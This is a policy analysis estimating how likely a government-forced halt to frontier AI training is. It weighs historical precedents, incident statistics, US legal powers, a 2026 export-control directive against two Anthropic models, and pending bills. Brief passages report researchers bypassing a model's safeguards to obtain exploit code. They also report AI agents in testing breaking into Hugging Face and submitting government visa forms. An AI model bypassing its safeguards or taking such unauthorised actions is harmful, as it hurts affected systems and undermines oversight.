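A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the model keep flying but told airlines to revise their flight manuals. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157. China grounded the model on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March, and the FAA, the last of the main regulators to act, on 13 March.

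The FAA's emergency order took effect immediately, and only aircraft already in the air could complete their flights. Investigators had not yet established what caused the crashes. They later traced them to a flight-control system that could push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and to weaknesses in pilot training and the FAA's certification of the design.

The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, more than twenty months after imposing it. No court intervened, though the order cost Boeing and its customers billions of dollars. Two features help to explain why it lasted much longer than the drilling ban. First, the MAX order, unlike Salazar's, had no expiry date, and flights could resume only after Boeing had changed the software, regulators had approved the change and airlines had retrained their pilots. As Perez puts it, the fleet returned on proof that the risk was gone.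 Second, two crashes of the same new model within five months were good evidence about every aircraft built to that design, whereas Feldman had objected that one bad rig was little evidence about the 33 wells halted by the drilling ban.

An AI halt that, like the MAX order, stays in force until safety is proven could last a long time, since developers and regulators have no agreed test for proving a training run safe. A halt with an end date, like the drilling ban, might expire or lose political support sooner. The MAX grounding left Airbus planes and Boeing's other models flying, so the AI equivalent would be a halt at one company.

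### Accidents that stopped nothing

The table includes only cases where something stopped, so estimating how often accidents lead to stops also requires counting the accidents after which business continued.

The Lion Air crash is one of several accidents after which regulators let the technology stay in use. In July 2013, a parked train carrying crude oil rolled downhill, derailed and exploded at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing forty-seven people. Canadian and US regulators ordered railways to secure their parked trains, but let them keep carrying oil. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver, and the cars stayed on the road. When the US safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023, the recall consisted of a software update.

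Perez made the only systematic count with a proper denominator, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He excluded cases in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213 incidents. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, platforms or cloud providers cut them off in 34, and an automatic cut-out stopped them in 32. Government agencies or executives ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, so public authorities stopped the system in 99 incidents, or 8% of the total.

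The 8% figure could be too low or too high. It is too low for a serious accident, because most of the incidents were far too small to provoke a government. But it includes stops of any length, so the share that lasted six months must be smaller, and nearly all the stops concerned systems in use rather than in training. The classification is also somewhat noisy, as Perez had two language models code every incident independently, and they agreed on what had stopped the system about 80% of the time.

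He also judged whether anyone could have stopped each system with the means and legal powers that existed. By his coding, when someone could have stopped a system, a government, company or other party did so about 41% of the time. The models' answers to this question matched only 60% of the time, so the percentage is uncertain. But it suggests a good chance that an official given the power to halt training would not use it.

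### Which past cases resemble AI training?

The broadest reference class is all new technologies, most of which governments never ban. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research group AI Impacts, acknowledges this but argues that frightening technologies are an exception. AI Impacts has also looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but did not. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and eleven it has not. Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need checking.

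These collections show that restraint is more common than people tend to remember. They can't supply a rate, because nobody has made a comparable list of the technologies that went ahead. They also include few orders to stop. The strongest case in the AI Impacts essay is American nuclear power. The essay says that someone in 1978 would have been amazed to learn that the country would build no new plants until 2023, though it concedes that these dates are not quite fair, since utilities finished one reactor in 2016 that they had begun in 1973. By its account, regulators tightened the rules until building a plant was no longer profitable. Rising costs of that kind could slow AI for decades without meeting the definition of a forced halt.

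Large potential value has not always kept a technology from being stopped. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even experiments. But nobody was earning that money, so no company lost revenue and no senator blocked a nomination over it. AI developers are more like the drillers, because they have customers and investors who would notice a halt immediately.

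Many people would instead class AI with the strategic technologies that states race to develop. The standard example of a failure to control such a technology is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from the episode. One is that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in someone else's lead. Another is that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail.

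Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear power regulation, because AI promises far more wealth and possibly a decisive military advantage. They cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which were meant to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers got around the bans from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to prevent AI from transforming the economy. But their argument is about restrictions that have to hold worldwide for decades while training gets cheaper. They accept that rules on very large training runs would be enforceable for some time, easily long enough for a six-month halt.

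Arms control also includes stops of six months or more. The United States and the Soviet Union both suspended nuclear tests from late 1958 until September 1961. The Soviet Union stopped alone from 1985 to 1987, and the United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992. In 1969 Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning such weapons but secretly kept developing them. Across five kinds of strategic weapon (nuclear, biological, chemical, missile and anti-satellite) over eighty years, these four stops give a rate of about 1% a year for each kind. Rivalry does not seem to make a stop impossible, but in all four cases governments halted their own programmes, and weapons laboratories kept designing bombs while tests were suspended.

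The rate is much higher among industries that have just had a serious accident. Perez's history and incident study describe eight accidents in enough detail to use: Deepwater Horizon, the 787 batteries, Lac-Mégantic, the Tesla crash of 2016, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the two 737 MAX crashes, and Cruise. Two of the eight, the second MAX crash and Cruise, led to a government stop of six months or more. Uber is arguably a third, since Arizona's governor barred it from testing on the state's roads, but the company had already stopped on its own.

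Two out of eight is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 65%. The true rate is almost certainly nearer the bottom of that range, because a scholar who studies stops naturally writes about accidents that led to interesting ones. If there were two to four comparable accidents without a six-month stop for each of the eight he describes, the rate falls to between 5% and 8%. The rate per fatal accident is lower still in aviation. Airliners have had several hundred fatal crashes worldwide since 1979, and the well-known cases where regulators then grounded a model for six months or more are the MAX and, in 2000, Concorde.

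| Reference class | Evidence | Rate of stops lasting six months |
|---|---|---|
| All new technologies | No usable count; most face no ban | Probably well below 0.4% a year |
| Contested civilian technologies, no accident | 2 stops in about 500 technology-years | 0.4% a year |
| Strategic weapons in a race between states | 4 stops in about 400 technology-years | 1% a year |
| Accidents that Perez describes in detail | 2 of 8 | 25% per accident |
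| The same, allowing for accidents left out | 2 of 24 to 2 of 40 | 5% to 8% per accident |
| AI incidents of any severity | 99 public stops in 1,213, of any length | 2% to 4% per incident, if a quarter to a half lasted six months |
| Fatal airliner crashes since 1979 | 2 in several hundred | Under 1% per crash |

The accident rows may differ because most air crashes have a local cause, such as weather, maintenance or pilot error, and grounding the aircraft model would not prevent the next one. The second MAX crash came so soon after the first that it implicated the design. To halt training, an AI accident would presumably also have to implicate the way a developer trains its models, which misuse or a faulty installation by one customer would not do.

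### Two rates

The fourteen technologies on the AI Impacts list can be used to estimate how often governments stop a technology without an accident provoking them. Four are too old, too vague or already covered above (airships, dietary rules, studies that paperwork prevented, and weapons). The other ten give about 500 technology-years over the fifty years since the mid-1970s. In that time, at least two government stops lasted six months or more without an accident provoking them: the Cambridge ban and Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops from the late 1990s, which *Efficacy of AI Activism* includes among the outcomes that protest helped bring about.

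Two stops in 500 technology-years is a rate of 0.4% a year, and with so few events the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 1.4%. The list is probably missing some stops, which would make the estimate too low, but it consists of technologies that met resistance, which pushes the estimate up. A rounded figure of 0.5% a year seems reasonable for AI, which is at least as contested as most of the ten technologies.

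The history of AI doesn't narrow the estimate much. No forced halt has occurred in the 3.7 years since the open letter of March 2023, but a period that long without one would be 96% likely if the chance of a halt were 1% a year, and 68% likely if it were 10%.

For the second rate, a serious accident is one that causes deaths or very large damage, draws national attention, and appears to result from how a developer built its system. This category is narrower than fatal air crashes and much narrower than entries in the AI Incident Database, so the rate should be above the 1% to 4% that those classes suggest. It should be below the 25% from Perez's eight accidents. A fair central estimate is that about 10% of serious accidents would lead to a six-month stop that binds at least one leading company, with a plausible range of 3% to 25%.

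A stop that binds the whole industry is rarer. None of the eight accidents produced one that lasted six months, and the drilling ban, which came closest, was made easier by a statute written for the purpose. Three Mile Island and Fukushima did lead to long industry-wide stops, although the American one covered only new licences. For a six-month stop of every frontier developer in a country, about 3% per serious accident is a better starting point. Both accident figures have to be multiplied by the chance of such an accident in a particular year to give the probability of a resulting stop.

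## Could a US president order training to stop, and would one?

Ken Salazar could suspend deepwater drilling in 2010 because the offshore leasing statute already gave him that power. But Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems, as Perez points out, so a president who wanted to halt training would have to adapt a law written for something else. The Trump administration did this in June 2026, when it used export controls to take two finished models out of use.

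### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that cloud customers register with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

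Commerce did not explain its concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after the company refused.

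Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, that nobody had shown it a harmful result, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

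Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a smaller AI system, called a classifier, to screen requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

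In the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI did so under protest, according to Perez. It had released the model by 9 July. The government issued no order. It relied on voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had made with a federal AI safety institute in August 2024. Officials had extended these agreements to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026.

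Both episodes are good evidence that this administration can act quickly and is willing to intervene. The Commerce Department acted three days after the release, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known time the US has used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. But the government only restricted access to finished models. Anthropic remained free to train, and even had to train a classifier to restore access to them. The controls also lasted only 18 days, and would have had to stay in force until 12 December to reach six months.

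### Export controls and foreign staff

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations it issues under that law. It can send a single company a private "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a certain kind of export, effective immediately. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The rules also cover "deemed exports". If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a colleague from India who is not a permanent US resident, the law may treat that as an export to India.

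The rules on deemed exports could restrict training more than any other part of the law. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, because they are the technology itself. The people who train a model work with its weights directly, so a letter covering an unfinished model could bar every employee who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident from working on it. Rozenshtein warns that this might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever had worried the government.

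Losing those researchers could interrupt a training run for weeks while the company reorganised its teams. It would not necessarily end the run, because a company that trains in an American data centre with only citizens and permanent residents exports nothing. A developer that trains abroad is more exposed, since it has to send its weights or training software across a border.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines several legal weaknesses in the June letter. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreign nationals of every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use it feared. It also treated using a model over the internet as a "release" of technology, although users never see the weights or source code. Commerce's 2016 guidance said that potential access alone is not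 a release, and the department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

Commerce could answer that foreign rivals use their access to a model to copy its abilities, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. An export attorney writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, reasoning that its authority is very broad and that officials may stop an export first and argue the technical merits later. One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but no court had settled the question by the time Commerce lifted the controls.

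An order against foreign staff on a training team would avoid the weakest part of the government's argument, because giving someone the weights probably counts as a release. Commerce would still have to make the weights subject to export controls, either by letter or by adding them to its list of controlled items. The Biden administration had created a listing for them, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Export controls therefore have a stronger legal basis against a training team than they had against Fable's users, but they can remove only the team's foreign staff.

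The Commerce Department has more power over foreign developers. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A company that depended on rented chips might have to abandon a large training run, but the rule, like other chip controls, is not a forced halt.

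### Emergency economic powers

If a president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets them block or regulate certain transactions, including those involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury uses this law for sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

An American company training a model on its own chips in Texas is not an obvious foreign threat, so the president would need a connection to another country, such as spies stealing the weights or a foreign investor holding part of the company. On an aggressive reading of the law, a foreign shareholding might allow the government to freeze the developer's assets. That would stop the training, but also the payroll and every product the company sells, so it is better suited to destroying a company than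 to pausing its training.

Harvard Law Review considers this law an even weaker basis for the June directive than export controls. Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", and the company that sued in June argues that Fable and its answers qualify. That exemption would probably protect a chatbot's output better than it would protect a training run. An existing emergency order from 2019 deals with foreign threats to American communications technology, but its purpose is to keep dangerous foreign products out of the country.

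A president could also claim authority directly from the Constitution. Harry Truman did so in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows a president to make companies fill the government's orders before those of other customers and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. Presidents normally use it to increase the supply of something. Joe Biden relied on it in 2023 for the executive order that made developers report large training runs.

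A president could use the power to allocate facilities to stop training, by assigning a developer's data centres to military work and leaving it with nothing to train on. In October 1942 the US War Production Board used a similar allocation clause in a wartime law to order nonessential gold mines to shut, so that their equipment and workers could go to more useful mining. The order stayed in force until mid-1945, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the government owed the owners no compensation.

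The closure of the gold mines is a better precedent for a long halt than anything that happened in June 2026, but the country was fighting a world war and did not need the gold. A president would now have to argue that national defence required less frontier AI, while the Pentagon was buying it and officials were warning about China. The argument would be easier if the president wanted the chips for a military project, but that might lead to more frontier training under government control. The act also limits a president's power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, and its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

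### Contracts and requests

Even if a government can't order a company to stop training, it can make training more expensive. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was still in force on 15 June, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Anthropic was challenging the designation in court, and Rozenshtein calls it legally dubious. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's broad reading, the designation could have ended frontier training at Anthropic, even though it doesn't mention training. Most lawyers favour a narrower reading, under which the company would lose only military business.

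Requests are easier for the government to make than orders, and they leave a court little to review. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Companies can also refuse, as Anthropic did if Sacks's account is right. The government then turned to a binding order, and other developers have presumably learned that a request about a release may be the last step before an order. A request to stop training would be less threatening, since none of the powers above fits training well. Even so, a company that depends on federal contracts, export licences and goodwill might give in, especially if officials asked for a few weeks at a time and never mentioned six months. Such a halt would look voluntary unless someone documented the pressure.

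### What Executive Order 14,409 rules out

Ten days before the June directive, Trump signed an order that seems to rule out such a directive, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In it, he asks the National Security Agency to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models", and invites their developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get them. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

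The clause covers training as well as release, because it mentions development. But it says only that this section of the order creates no licensing power. It doesn't forbid officials to use powers they already have, and section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give to federal agencies, so Commerce could impose a licence requirement on Fable and Mythos ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 3(c) is therefore better evidence of what the administration wanted in June than of what it can do. A developer couldn't enforce it in court, since the order creates no rights against the government, and Trump or any later president could revoke the order with a signature.

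### What the administration has said and done

Trump had nearly signed a stricter version in May. A draft provided for voluntary reviews of up to 90 days before release, while some companies wanted 14, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. Trump put off the signing and told reporters that it "gets in the way" and "could've been a blocker" to America's lead over China. An adviser said that industry figures, including Sacks, had objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Since Trump saw even a voluntary 90-day review as an obstacle, he is unlikely to favour a compulsory six-month stop as general policy.

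The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, asks even less of the companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. They agreed to four layers of checks on their models:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment"
- an internal team to check that those controls work
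- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive reports

None of the four layers of the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders sets out a condition under which a company must stop training. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. The accord names no common auditor or test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It is also legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories accepted that its terms might later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police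 yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance, speaking at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to make recommendations. Its members include Vance and Hegseth, and Sacks is an outside participant. The task force is to examine whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches, and what harm excessive regulation might do (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with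 a 120-day clock*).

Clayton has talked more like a regulator than Trump has. In an interview on 17 October, he said that Americans want to know the government is the "cop on the beat", and that companies are responsible when their systems break into websites. His task force had already taken up its first case, which was much less serious than a break-in. While Anthropic was testing its AI agents between May and August 2026, they submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He announced no halt to testing or training, and in the same interview he said the government should stay informed while "not holding people back".

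Later steps follow the same pattern. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Reuters reports that at the White House on 3 December, the accord's companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A day later, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) still described Trump as rejecting fears of losing control of AI and insisting that nobody can slow its development.

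### Why it might halt one developer anyway

None of this protected Anthropic in June, when Commerce issued the broadest order of its kind even though the administration had just boasted of removing "bureaucratic constraints" on AI. An administration that declines to write general rules still has to respond when something alarms it, and Just Security suggests that one-off private directives may then be its only option. Opposition to regulation makes an industry-wide halt less likely, but it may raise the chance of sudden orders against single companies.

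The usual objection to a halt, that China would catch up, is also weaker when the order covers one company. Anthropic's American competitors would carry on, and some would benefit. The government reportedly had no plans in June to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order by recalling that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever". If officials already see a company as an opponent, they may need less evidence to act against it.

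Some of the dangers now also arise before release, so blocking a release would not prevent them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's agents filled in visa forms during testing. If a company already in conflict with the Pentagon had a model in training that attacked a federal system, or lost the model's weights to foreign spies, officials might ask it to stop its training runs until it had secured them. If it refused, they could bar its foreign staff, threaten its contracts and try to use one of the emergency statutes. The halt could last more than six months if officials demanded proof of safety before lifting it, as happened with the 737 MAX.

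### Why it probably would not

That scenario requires everything to go wrong at once, and the June dispute suggests that the halt would end early. The government was up against the frontier developer it liked least, over what Sacks described as a cyber weapon, and still settled within three weeks for a better classifier and promises of cooperation. Both sides wanted a quick end. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted one because a long ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A six-month halt to training would damage confidence much more, and the administration has tied its success to that industry. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, Trump pressed the board to bring him back, and it did.

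Relations with Anthropic have also improved. Dario Amodei signed the accord in September, and Anthropic was at the White House in December. Officials can usually get what they want from a cooperative developer without an order, particularly now that developers have shown they will pause voluntarily. Anthropic would also have much better reasons to sue over an order to stop training than it had in June, when its models were back before a court could have ruled.

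A rough probability depends on how often the government will issue binding orders against a frontier developer, how many of those orders would stop all of the developer's frontier training, and how many of those halts would last six months. This administration has issued one binding order against frontier models in its first 22 months, or about one every two years. It came within months of the first models with serious hacking ability, so one a year is a better guess from here on. That order did not stop training. The central estimate is that 5% of orders would do so, because the available laws are a poor fit and blocking a release is easier. Such a halt would have a 15% chance of lasting six months, given the quick settlement in June and the likelihood of a lawsuit.

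| Judgment | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal orders against a frontier developer, per year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that stop all of its frontier training | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those that last six months | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Resulting hazard rate, per year | 0.05% | 0.75% | 4.5% |

The three judgments are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so about 0.2% to 3% a year is more realistic than the table's full range. The central figure of 0.75% is close to the 0.5% a year estimated from other contested technologies, though the two estimates are not independent. Part of the 0.75% comes from orders that would follow a serious accident, so adding it to a separate estimate for accidents would count those halts twice.

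An order stopping every American developer seems less than a tenth as likely as an order stopping one company. The administration could not argue that competitors can carry on, and it would have to show that a danger found at one company existed at all of them. Salazar's drilling ban failed in court on that second point. These estimates apply only to the current administration, which leaves office in January 2029.

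## Could Congress or a state pass a pause?

Unlike a president, Congress could write a law designed to stop training, and two members have proposed one. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version a day later. The bill would halt training nationwide, almost certainly for longer than six months. But until January 2029, it would need either Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

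### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. Only the pause would stop training at once.

The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. GPT-4 took about twice that much computing in 2022, by common estimates, so the pause would cover systems well below today's frontier. Until it ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The ban on fine-tuning means a developer could not stop pretraining but continue reinforcement learning. Models already on sale could apparently remain on sale, but their developers could not retrain them to fix flaws.

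The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The permanent ban would have no such end point, so its definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed this to AI that exceeds human performance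 across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

Another clause could make the ban affect developers much sooner. It prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If a court agreed, developers might not be able to resume frontier training even after the department wrote its rules.

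The penalties are severe enough that companies would probably obey. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. The government could also cancel companies' charters and force them to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

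### Why the pause would outlast six months

New federal bodies take a long time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. The Department of Homeland Security opened within two months of the law that created it, but it combined 22 existing agencies that already had staff and rules. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would start with little of either. The president would have to nominate a secretary and the Senate would have to confirm one, and the department would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay far more than the civil service does. It would then have to write rules, which normally means publishing a draft, taking public comments and answering them, a process that often takes more than a year for major rules.

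The "fully staffed" condition is also odd, since large agencies always have vacancies. Read literally, it would let a president who disliked the law prolong the pause by not nominating anyone.

The pause could end early if a court suspended the law, Congress amended it under pressure from investors, or a sympathetic secretary raised the computing threshold above the size of current training runs. None of these is likely within six months, so a reasonable estimate is an 85% chance that the pause would last that long once it took effect.

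### The other bills

The most prominent alternative is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), co-written by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that in November Trahan was revising the bill to expand safety incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Nothing in the reported version would let the government stop a training run.

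Republican Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI. It would bar companies from deploying systems they had not submitted for testing, but not from training them. Sanders's earlier bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop companies from building new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards.

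Members of Congress have also been trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced American chips or renting them remotely. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding some chip restrictions.

| Bill | What it would restrict | Could it stop frontier training? | For how long? |
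|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training, modification and release above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, nationwide | Until a new department has staff and rules; probably a year or more |
| FRONTIER Act, as rewritten | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | No | – |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release without federal testing | No | – |
| Data-centre construction moratorium | New buildings | No, though it would limit growth | – |
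| Chip provisions for the defence bill | Chinese access to chips | No, though Chinese runs would shrink | – |

Only one of the five would force a halt, and its supporters are a small part of Congress. Outside groups that want more regulation have mostly asked for less than that. Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Marcus (2026) says a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. He has wanted a federal AI agency since 2023, but he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and would bind only the United States.

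### The votes

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 left Democrats with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting independents such as Sanders who sit with them. Republicans have at least 173 House seats and 44 Senate seats. A bill needs a simple majority in each chamber, but senators can block most bills by prolonging debate (a filibuster) unless 60 of them vote to end it. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override him with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

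| Step | Votes needed, if everyone votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | Republicans needed if one Democrat in ten refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 10 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 0 | 1 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 57 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 17 |

A united Democratic Party could override a veto with the votes of about a sixth of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators. If one in ten Democrats voted no, the override would need a third of House Republicans and nearly two-fifths of Republican senators.

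Far more than one in ten Democrats would probably refuse to support a compulsory pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original supporters, wants a pause at the top of the party's agenda from "day 1". But Trahan is working on audits, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked in September for an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards. Casar himself acknowledges that some people object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. In November more than two dozen House members of both parties formed a caucus to curb the dangers of AI, as Lau and colleagues put it, "without sacrificing American leadership". Democrats have also not agreed on which committee should handle AI, and some incoming chairs have lobbied against a special panel because it would take work from their own committees.

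Some Republicans worry about advanced AI. In September, Sanders attended a conference on it alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Earlier that month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But Republicans who worry about AI may not trust a new federal department with the power to stop it. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary, says the dangers "deserve to be taken seriously" but questions how well Washington could oversee the technology and warns that the new department could become politicised.

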